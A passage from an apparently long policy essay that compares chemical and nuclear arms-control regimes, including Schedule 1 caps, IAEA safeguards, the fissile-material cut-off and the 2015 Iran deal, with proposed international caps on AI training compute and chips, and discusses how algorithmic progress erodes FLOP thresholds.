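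The history of biological weapons suggests another drawback of publishing research. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet programme learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, which emphasised spreading germs through the air. The Soviets also apparently obtained and copied technical details of biological munitions that the Pentagon had carelessly published. Publication removes a company's private advantage over its competitors, but it also gives the results to everyone else, including countries that have not agreed to slow down. Some AI safety research, such as work on how to defeat a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish in full. Companies can redact the dangerous parts, but AI Futures Project wants auditors to make sure that companies publish any capabilities progress, so the auditors would again have to decide what the research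 is good for each time a company redacts something.

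## Quantity caps: the one-tonne limit on the most dangerous chemicals

Judging the purpose of research takes expertise, and the researchers can always dispute the answer. A cap on quantity needs less judgement, because inspectors mostly have to measure. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates most chemicals by purpose, but it also limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 1 lists the chemicals that are most useful as weapons and have little or no other use, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. MIRI's proposed cap on the FLOP in a training run looks like the same kind of rule.

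### What the convention allows

Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets four conditions that a state must meet before it may make, acquire, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical:

- The chemical is for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Industry, farming and law enforcement, which are permitted purposes for other toxic chemicals, do not count.
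- Its type and quantity are "strictly limited" to what those purposes can justify.
- The state holds no more than one tonne at any time.
- The state acquires no more than one tonne in any year, whether it makes the chemicals, takes them from old weapons stocks or receives them from abroad.

The one-tonne limit applies to a state's Schedule 1 chemicals combined, so a state with 700 kilograms of mustard gas may hold no more than 300 kilograms of sarin.

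A state can break either the one-tonne limit on stock or the one-tonne limit on yearly acquisition while keeping the other, so neither is redundant. Suppose a state makes 600 kilograms of sarin in January to test gas masks, uses it all by June, then makes another 600 kilograms in July and uses that by December. It never holds more than 600 kilograms, so it keeps the stock limit, but it exceeds the yearly limit by 200 kilograms. A second state makes 700 kilograms one year, stores it, and makes 700 more the next. It keeps the yearly limit both times but ends up with 1,400 kilograms, which breaks the stock limit.

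If the rule limited only stocks, a state could run a production line all year as long as it claimed to be using up the output. Its staff would get practice at making nerve agent in bulk, and inspectors would have to rely on the state's own account of how much it had consumed.

The annex also limits equipment. A state that wants more than small amounts must make them at one site, the "single small-scale facility". The production lines there may not be set up for continuous operation, so staff have to work in batches. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres between them. Smaller amounts may come from other places:

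| Amount per year | Place | Purposes | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 tonne, the national limit | The single small-scale facility | All four | Yes |
| Up to 10 kg | One other facility | Protective | Yes |
| More than 100 g and up to 10 kg per facility | Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Less than 100 g per laboratory | Any laboratory | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

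Part VI sets no maximum number of facilities in the third row, but a state gains nothing by opening more of them, because a hundred facilities making 10 kilograms each would use up its one-tonne limit. The laboratories in the last row are not inspected, but it would take more than 10,000 of them to make a tonne.

A state must describe a new small-scale facility, including diagrams and an equipment list, at least 180 days before work starts there. Each year it declares what the facility made, consumed and shipped, the largest amount in storage at any time, and what it expects to make the following year. Inspectors visit the facility and monitor it with instruments installed there. They mainly check that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total stays within one tonne.

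### Thresholds that trigger inspection

The convention does not cap production of the chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, which have more civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient, is on Schedule 2. Phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics, is on Schedule 3. Instead, member countries have to declare any plant that makes more than a set amount of one of these chemicals, and plants above a higher threshold are also open to inspection.

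Under the 2022 revision of OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), governments may report their Schedule 3 totals in kilotonnes, and one kilotonne is a thousand times a country's entire Schedule 1 allowance. The handbook also has a category for plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents. The threshold for this category is an amount that would be a gross violation for a Schedule 1 chemical.

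The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a hard cap on chemicals with very little civilian demand, and reporting thresholds for chemicals that an industry depends on. Members give up almost nothing by accepting the cap, since no legitimate business needs a tonne of sarin.

### MIRI's limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training at 10²³, and reporting starts at 10²². *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller version, and its rules for runs between the reporting threshold and the cap are much stricter than those in Schedules 2 and 3. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve each run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. In *Article IV*, the version on the website for MIRI's book,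 a run may go ahead if after 30 days the agency has neither responded nor given notice that it needs longer.

Post-training has a lower cap because of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had already released the weights of many of these. A treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop anyone from improving them greatly.

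The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would be affected. At the low precision that developers often use for training, each chip can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If half of that capacity goes to useful work, 16 chips manage

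16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

The chips in a permitted cluster would take about 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. The ban starts at a hundred times as much, which would take them about two years. The billion-weight model described earlier would need only about two hours, so someone with such a cluster can train small models freely.

The 500-litre limit on reaction vessels has a similar effect. A litre of sarin weighs a little over a kilogram, so even vessels full of pure product would hold little more than half a tonne, and a real batch would yield less. A state that wanted a large stock would have to run batch after batch at a site that inspectors visit. Each country may have only one such facility, but the draft sets no limit on the number of 16-chip clusters. Ten clusters could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under eleven weeks if they worked together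 without losing speed. To prevent this, the draft forbids owners to network their clusters and restricts research on training methods that would work across scattered sites.

The 10²⁴ FLOP cap would also restrict far more legitimate activity than the one-tonne limit does. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would in effect treat every leading language model like a Schedule 1 chemical, although hundreds of millions of people use such models for ordinary work.

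### Totals and single runs

The chemical cap applies to a country's total, but the FLOP cap applies to each run separately, so under the draft a company could train a hundred models at 9 × 10²³ FLOP each if the inspectors approved every run.

The difference is justified because quantities of nerve agent add up in a way that models do not. An army with a hundred stores of 10 kilograms has a tonne to use. But a hundred models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶, much as a hundred chess beginners cannot pool their skill to beat a grandmaster. The draft is meant to prevent anyone from creating a single, extremely capable model, so it makes sense to limit the size of the largest run.

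Some computation does add up across runs, though. A developer could post-train the same model ten times with 9 × 10²² FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the post-training cap. The draft's definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same weights count as one. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and a patient developer could do many of those in a row. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the FLOP ever used to train a set of weights.

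Experiments also add up, since a developer allowed to train a hundred models can compare a hundred training methods and keep the best. A cap on each run does little to prevent this. The closest the draft comes to a national total is a clause that would let its Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Like the one-tonne yearly limit on chemicals, this would restrict what a state could build up over time, whatever the state said it was doing with the chips.

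### A FLOP buys more each year

A fixed cap on training FLOPs permits more capable models each year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and better data. The one-tonne limit on chemicals does not loosen in this way, because a kilogram of sarin is as toxic today as it was when diplomats signed the convention in 1993.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a single capability scale to them, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

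C = k × ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, on the assumption that models of the same generation share a training recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, which is how far ln F can fall in a year without any loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, the computation needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold a year.

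The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. It depends heavily on k, which differs between Llama generations. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of threefold.

Progress may also be slower for smaller runs. According to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many algorithmic improvements help little in small runs and more in large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that size, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they total about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Patel and Han used fairly easy tests and looked only at pretraining,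 which may explain some of the gap between this and the sixfold estimate. Still, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP probably erodes more slowly than progress at the frontier would suggest.

Even the slow rate matters within a few years. The table below shows how much computation a developer would need three years from now to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and how long the permitted 16 chips would take to perform it.

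| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10²³ | 15 weeks |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |

At the sixfold rate, a model that the draft treats as too dangerous to train today would, in three years, take too little compute to require reporting. At the threefold rate, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 by August 2026 with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the cap.

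*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large amounts of computing, because hidden clusters might soon be big enough to matter. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the important question is how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require.

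The clusters that MIRI would leave unmonitored are far too small to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a useful time, since sixteen H100s would need 200 years. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need about four months, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one that large. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips. Such a site would need more than three years today, but after one year of sixfold progress it could produce an equally capable model in six or seven months. backslashN is therefore right about the direction, although small hidden clusters are not yet a way to train a model like the leading ones of 2026.

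### Lowering the cap

The draft includes a procedure for revising the thresholds. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of its technical agency can change the FLOP thresholds or the chip limit immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would begin with two members, the US and China, and both would have to agree, so either government could make the change lapse by withholding its approval.

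The chemical convention has been slow to adapt, even though chemistry changes less than AI. Its one-tonne cap covers only listed chemicals, so it doesn't apply to a new nerve agent until states add the agent to Schedule 1, though in the meantime the general purpose criterion still makes the agent illegal as a weapon. States first amended the lists in 2019, according to the OPCW, 26 years after the convention was signed and a year after the Skripal poisoning. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. A FLOP cap would need revision every year or so, and each revision would outlaw training that companies had been doing legally, whereas adding a new nerve agent to a list threatens no comparable business.

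Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce, because the chip limit has to fall too. To match threefold progress, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. At the sixfold rate, it would be below one chip after two years. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. They write that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

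Another option is to limit the result of training instead of the computation that goes into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on several measurements, including pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring what its models do. Better algorithms lower the loss, so they would bring a model closer to the limit even if it took less computation to train. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stay within a limit on loss alone and still make its model much more capable in post-training. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they settled on limiting FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities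 before it is trained.

The draft's main answer to erosion is to restrict the research that causes it. It would prohibit or control work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and on better AI chips, while permitting research for specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Its definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, which accounted for most of the gain that Patel and Han measured. Enforcing this would mean supervising thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. The Chemical Weapons Convention can leave research open without weakening its cap, because no discovery will make a tonne of sarin more poisonous.

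## Stopping the production of fissile material

Nuclear agreements concentrate on *fissile material*, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. They leave most research alone and do little to restrict knowledge of how to build a bomb. A cut-off would end the production of fissile material for weapons, while an enrichment cap lets a state keep producing uranium fuel but limits enrichment to well below the level used in weapons. Both measures have counterparts in limits on AI training, and both leave a government with material or equipment it could use later.

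### Material rather than designs

A bomb design is information, so a state can copy it, hide it and keep it indefinitely, whereas fissile material takes a large industrial plant to make, and inspectors can weigh it. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power stations need about 4 percent, weapons typically use about 90 percent, and uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, forms inside reactors.

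The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work as if a state might already have everything for a bomb except the material. The IAEA's glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The estimates assume that the state has already built the factories, rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks, and uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235 would take 3 to 12 months. The assumption is too pessimistic for most countries, but it means inspectors don't have to find out what designs a state has.

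The Non-Proliferation Treaty (UNODA text) rests on a bargain about this material. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to make or acquire them. Article IV affirms every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy if it keeps that promise. Article III connects the two by requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called *safeguards*, on all fissionable material in their peaceful activities. The checks must not hamper their economic development.

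None of these articles limits how much uranium a state may enrich, or to what level. A state can therefore legally do most of the work towards a bomb, as long as it declares the material and has a peaceful use for it. Article X then lets it leave the treaty on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Safeguards as bookkeeping

Safeguards work like an audit. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that comes in, goes out or stays in storage, and inspectors check these records against their own measurements, seals and cameras. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 89.5, the missing half-kilogram is called "material unaccounted for", and either measurement error or theft could explain it.

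The IAEA uses a benchmark called the *significant quantity* to decide how much missing material matters. It is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The benchmark is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

A plant that handles 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within half a percent could be wrong by 10 kilograms, which is more than the benchmark of one significant quantity. A state could conceal a diversion within that error by repeatedly taking amounts well below the benchmark, such as half a kilogram. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. A developer who splits post-training into many runs, each below a FLOP threshold, would be using the same method.

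The benchmark itself is disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, or about one kilogram for plutonium. The critique also gives the example of 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and so counts as one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

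Bookkeeping also covers only what inspectors know about. After secret nuclear material was discovered in some states that had accepted full safeguards, the IAEA began in the early 1990s to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement under which states report more, including their uranium mines.

### The cut-off treaty and existing stocks

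The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards on all their material. They give the IAEA a list of facilities, and it chooses which of these to inspect. A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban these five states, and nuclear-armed states outside the NPT such as India and Pakistan, from producing any more fissile material for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for the talks, but left open whether the treaty would cover material that states had already made. There is still no treaty, largely because states disagree on that question.

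Existing stocks matter because a ban on new production can preserve one state's lead over another. Suppose one state has enough material for 200 warheads, while its rival has enough for 100 and makes enough for ten more each year. Without a ban, the second state would catch up in ten years. A ban would prevent that and would hardly affect the first state. Pakistan sees itself in the second state's position relative to India. It wants the treaty to deal with existing stocks, and because the conference decides by consensus, it has been able to block negotiations. The US, Russia, Britain and France have already stopped making fissile material for weapons and want the treaty to cover only future production.

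Even the treaty's name reflects the dispute. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2008), a group of independent experts, writes it as "FM(C)T", with the C for "cutoff" in brackets, because a treaty that also reduced stocks would do more than cut off production.

A ban on new production is easier to verify than a limit on existing stocks. Inspectors would mainly have to watch enrichment plants and the plants that separate plutonium, as they already do in other countries. Checking stocks would require governments to reveal how much military material they hold and prove that they had not kept some back. But a ban on new production alone would let governments keep building warheads from existing material until it ran out.

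Submarines complicate both versions. Some navies fuel their submarines with highly enriched uranium, and even a state under full safeguards may withdraw material from inspection for naval propulsion after making an arrangement with the IAEA. A training cut-off that exempted military models would have a similar gap.

### The arithmetic of enrichment

Most enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each machine separates the two kinds of atom only a little, so the gas has to pass through many of them. Engineers measure the effort in *separative work units*, or SWU. The calculation starts from a value function,

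V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material becomes purer in either direction. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, called tails, the work is

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed).

Take 1 kilogram of product at 90 percent, natural feed at 0.711 percent and tails at 0.3 percent. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so

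F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218 kg,

and the tails weigh 217 kilograms. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Using unrounded weights, the work comes to about 193 SWU.

Now suppose the plant pauses at 4 percent. It needs 24.2 kilograms of uranium at 4 percent to make 1 kilogram at 90 percent, and each kilogram at 4 percent takes 5.28 SWU to produce. Reaching 4 percent therefore takes 128 SWU, or two-thirds of the total. The table gives the same calculation for other levels.

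| Uranium-235 | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU already spent | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 | 124 | 64% |
| 4% | 24.2 | 128 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 193 | 100% |

Enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of that removal happens before the uranium reaches 4 percent uranium-235. The percentages obscure this because 4 is much closer to 0.7 than to 90. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. If a plant lost none of the seven, it would have to remove about 825 other atoms to reach 4 percent, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent.

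### Breakout time and the 2015 Iran deal

*Breakout time* is how long a state would need to go from permitted activity to a usable weapon or forbidden capability. For uranium, analysts usually count the time until the state has enough material for one bomb. That time is the separative work still needed divided by the amount the state's centrifuges can do in a year.

According to The Straits Times' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026), the agreement between Iran and six world powers was designed to extend the time Iran would need for a bomb from two or three months to a year. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to cut its centrifuges from 19,000 to 6,100. It diluted the excess uranium or shipped it abroad, which reduced its stockpile by 98 percent, according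 to American figures. In return, the US, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions.

The arithmetic shows why the deal needed all three limits. A significant quantity of uranium-235 is 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,360 SWU to make from natural uranium. Assuming for illustration that each centrifuge does 0.8 SWU a year, Iran would have needed about four months to make this much with 19,000 centrifuges. If it had started with a large stock already enriched to 3.67 percent, only the last third of the work would have remained, and it could have finished in about six weeks. The official estimate of how long Iran would have needed before the deal lies between these two figures.

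With 6,100 centrifuges, the same work takes about 13 months starting from natural uranium. Using the permitted stock would shorten that by only two or three months, because 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent contains at most 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. If the deal had capped only the level of enrichment, Iran could have stockpiled uranium at 3.67 percent and kept the breakout time short.

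### What became of the deal

President Trump withdrew the US from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying with it. Iran began to breach the limits in 2019, and eventually enriched uranium to near weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and later that year the UN restored its own sanctions on Iran. The Straits Times describes the deal as "effectively dead".

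The strikes had roughly the effect that a cut-off treaty would have. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but not necessarily the uranium Iran had already enriched. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. At 60 percent enrichment, that amount would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By the table above, enriching enough of it to 90 percent for one bomb would take only about 126 SWU. The 6,100 centrifuges allowed under the 2015 deal could do that in nine or ten days.

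The US and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) judges that the new attacks did not fundamentally change the state of Iran's nuclear programme. In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum to stop the fighting and negotiate a nuclear agreement within 60 days. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The deadline passed in August without a nuclear agreement.

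By late November, Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was still the main obstacle in the talks. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran had again refused to send it abroad. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described the talks as stalled over the stockpile. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, inspectors had not been inside any of the bombed sites since June 2025. In the latest quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

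Inspectors can be uncertain about production as well. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 strikes, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

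The Arms Control Association thinks any new deal should be judged by whether it significantly lengthens the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and whether inspectors would detect a breach soon enough for other countries to respond. It warns against copying the terms of the 2015 deal, because Iran's routes to a bomb have changed. Cutting the number of centrifuges helps much less when a state may already have done 98 percent of the enrichment work.

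### Existing models under a training cut-off

The closest AI equivalent of a centrifuge is a chip. Both are scarce machines whose work can be measured, in SWU for centrifuges and FLOP for chips, and both are easier to track than technical knowledge. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through their supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor, rather than relying on finding secret data centres. However, design improvements are harder to ignore in AI than in nuclear control because, although a skilled bomb designer can make do with less plutonium, better training methods keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given capability.

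If governments banned all further training, existing models could still run, just as a cut-off treaty would leave existing plutonium in warheads. The country with the best models on the day of the ban would keep its lead. A country that was behind would have the same objection as Pakistan, and might refuse to sign unless the leader also gave up its strongest models or shared them. It would then be hard to verify that the leader had kept nothing back, as it is with military stocks of uranium.

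Existing models may be an even bigger gap in a limit on training than existing uranium is in a limit on production. Iran's last known stockpile would make about ten bombs, and each bomb would use up some of it, while a model can be used repeatedly without running out. McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that AI may take heavy investment to create at first, but that much of it is then relatively easy to copy or adapt.

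A ban on training would at least prevent further work on these models, if governments could enforce it. MIRI's lower cap on post-training is meant to do this, much as the Iran deal let Iran keep a small stock of uranium but not enrich it further.

### Pretraining as partial enrichment

Pretraining may account for most of the computation needed to make a dangerous model, just as enriching uranium to 4 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training. A developer that starts with a suitable pretrained model has only one-eleventh of the computation left to do. On 10,000 H100 chips running at half their capacity, as in the earlier calculations, pretraining and post-training together would take a little over four months, but post-training alone would take 12 days.

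An agreement that let developers keep such models would therefore have to restrict chips severely to achieve a long breakout time. Stretching those 12 days to a year would mean leaving the developer with only about 320 H100s. If the developer had more, inspectors would need to detect forbidden post-training within days or weeks, and governments would have to agree on a response just as fast.

These figures depend entirely on the assumed split between pretraining and post-training. If post-training also took 10²⁶ FLOP, pretraining would account for only half of the total computation, and the remaining work would take almost four months. The two-thirds figure for uranium follows from the value function and the chosen tails, and it is the same for every country and every year. No physical law fixes the ratio for AI, where developers choose how to divide their computation and change the split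 as their methods improve. Scher and Thiergart use the size of pretraining as a stand-in for risk, but they accept that agreements may later have to focus on post-training or inference.

The point at which uranium becomes usable in a bomb is also much clearer than the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Uranium enriched to 4 percent cannot explode, however much of it a state has, and engineers know roughly what a bomb needs. A pretrained model can already do useful work and perhaps some harmful work, and nobody can say in advance how much post-training would make it dangerous. FLOP may not be the right measure of how close a model is to that point, since a small amount of training on the right data can matter more than a large amount on ordinary text.

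A state can also undo enrichment. If Iran diluted its stock to the level of natural uranium, as it did with some of its excess under the 2015 deal, it would have to repeat all the separative work to reach 90 percent. Similarly, deleting a pretrained model would force a developer to repeat the pretraining, but only if no copy of the weights survived.

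## Plutonium from power reactors and training data from AI use

Enriching uranium takes a purpose-built plant, but every uranium-fuelled power station produces plutonium, whether or not its owner wants any. A treaty that permits nuclear electricity therefore also permits states to make a bomb material. Running an AI model for customers has a comparable by-product, because the company can use the model's answers to train the next model. A rule that limited training but not inference would leave this supply of data untouched.

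### How a reactor breeds plutonium

Even after enrichment, nearly all the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some split more uranium-235 and keep the reaction going, while uranium-238 atoms absorb others. After absorbing a neutron, a uranium-238 atom usually turns into neptunium within about an hour, and into plutonium-239 within days. Some of the plutonium also splits, adding to the reactor's heat. According to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, a typical large reactor contains several hundred kilograms of plutonium while running.

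Such a reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. The Science Council's *Light water reactor vs the integral fast reactor fuel cycle* estimates that this leaves almost 19 tonnes of uranium, one tonne of fission products (the fragments of split atoms) and 250 kilograms of plutonium. Worldwide figures in *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones 2018) imply slightly less plutonium. Spent fuel under IAEA safeguards grows by 7,000 tonnes a year, and the plutonium in it grows by at least 70 tonnes. That is 1 percent, or 200 kilograms for every 20 tonnes of fuel. One large reactor therefore makes about 25 to 30 significant quantities of plutonium a year. According to WISE International, a campaign group, all power reactors together have produced more than 2,000 tonnes so far.

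Plutonium is hard to use while it remains in spent fuel. To obtain 8 kilograms, a state would have to process 640 to 800 kilograms of fuel so radioactive that workers can handle it only by remote control, behind thick shielding. Separating the plutonium is called *reprocessing*. Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026) outlines the standard method, in which a plant dissolves the fuel rods in nitric acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium with a solvent, leaving the fission products behind. Separated plutonium needs much less shielding, so it is far easier to move and work with.

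### Allowing reactors and discouraging separation

IAEA inspectors can track a reactor's fuel fairly easily before reprocessing. The fuel comes in assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them and point cameras at the storage pool. In a reprocessing plant the fuel becomes a liquid, and inspectors have to measure it, with the margin of error described earlier. A plant the size of La Hague in France can process 1,700 tonnes of fuel a year, according to Joule Post. If 1 percent of that is plutonium, a measurement error of half a percent would be 85 kilograms, more than ten significant quantities.

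The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both reactors and reprocessing, and the US at first helped to spread the technology. The physicist Charles Ferguson traces India's first nuclear explosion to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Canada gave India a research reactor called Cirus, the US supplied its first batch of heavy water, and India learned to reprocess the fuel from knowledge the programme had spread. In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a device containing plutonium from Cirus and described the explosion as peaceful. It had needed little besides a civilian reactor and the ability to separate plutonium, although Cirus was a modest reactor that generated no electricity, so India did not divert fuel from a power station.

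Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to show restraint in selling reprocessing and enrichment technology. In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the US indefinitely, hoping other countries would do the same. France, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union carried on with reprocessing.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) adds up governments' annual declarations. Its *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the world's separated civilian plutonium at about 379 tonnes (about 47,000 significant quantities) at the end of 2024, five tonnes more than a year earlier. Only 146 tonnes are under international safeguards. Britain owns 116.8 tonnes, France 99.25 and Russia 66.1. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes, mostly stored in Britain and France. China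 has declared nothing since its report for 2016, when it had 40.9 kilograms.

American restraint is now weakening too. An executive order of May 2025 directed the Department of Energy (DOE) to explore reprocessing and ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium (IPFM, 2025). The government has since made that plutonium available to industry, and in April 2026 DOE invited companies to propose reprocessing plants. According to Power Magazine, the reasons the US never recycled its fuel on a large scale include fears of proliferation, changing policy and decades of cheap uranium. The restraint may therefore have lasted partly because it cost American companies little.

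Still, the effort to discourage separation has had some success. Joule Post cites an IAEA figure that about 30 percent of the spent fuel unloaded since the 1950s has been reprocessed. Most of the plutonium that power reactors have made remains in the fuel.

### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

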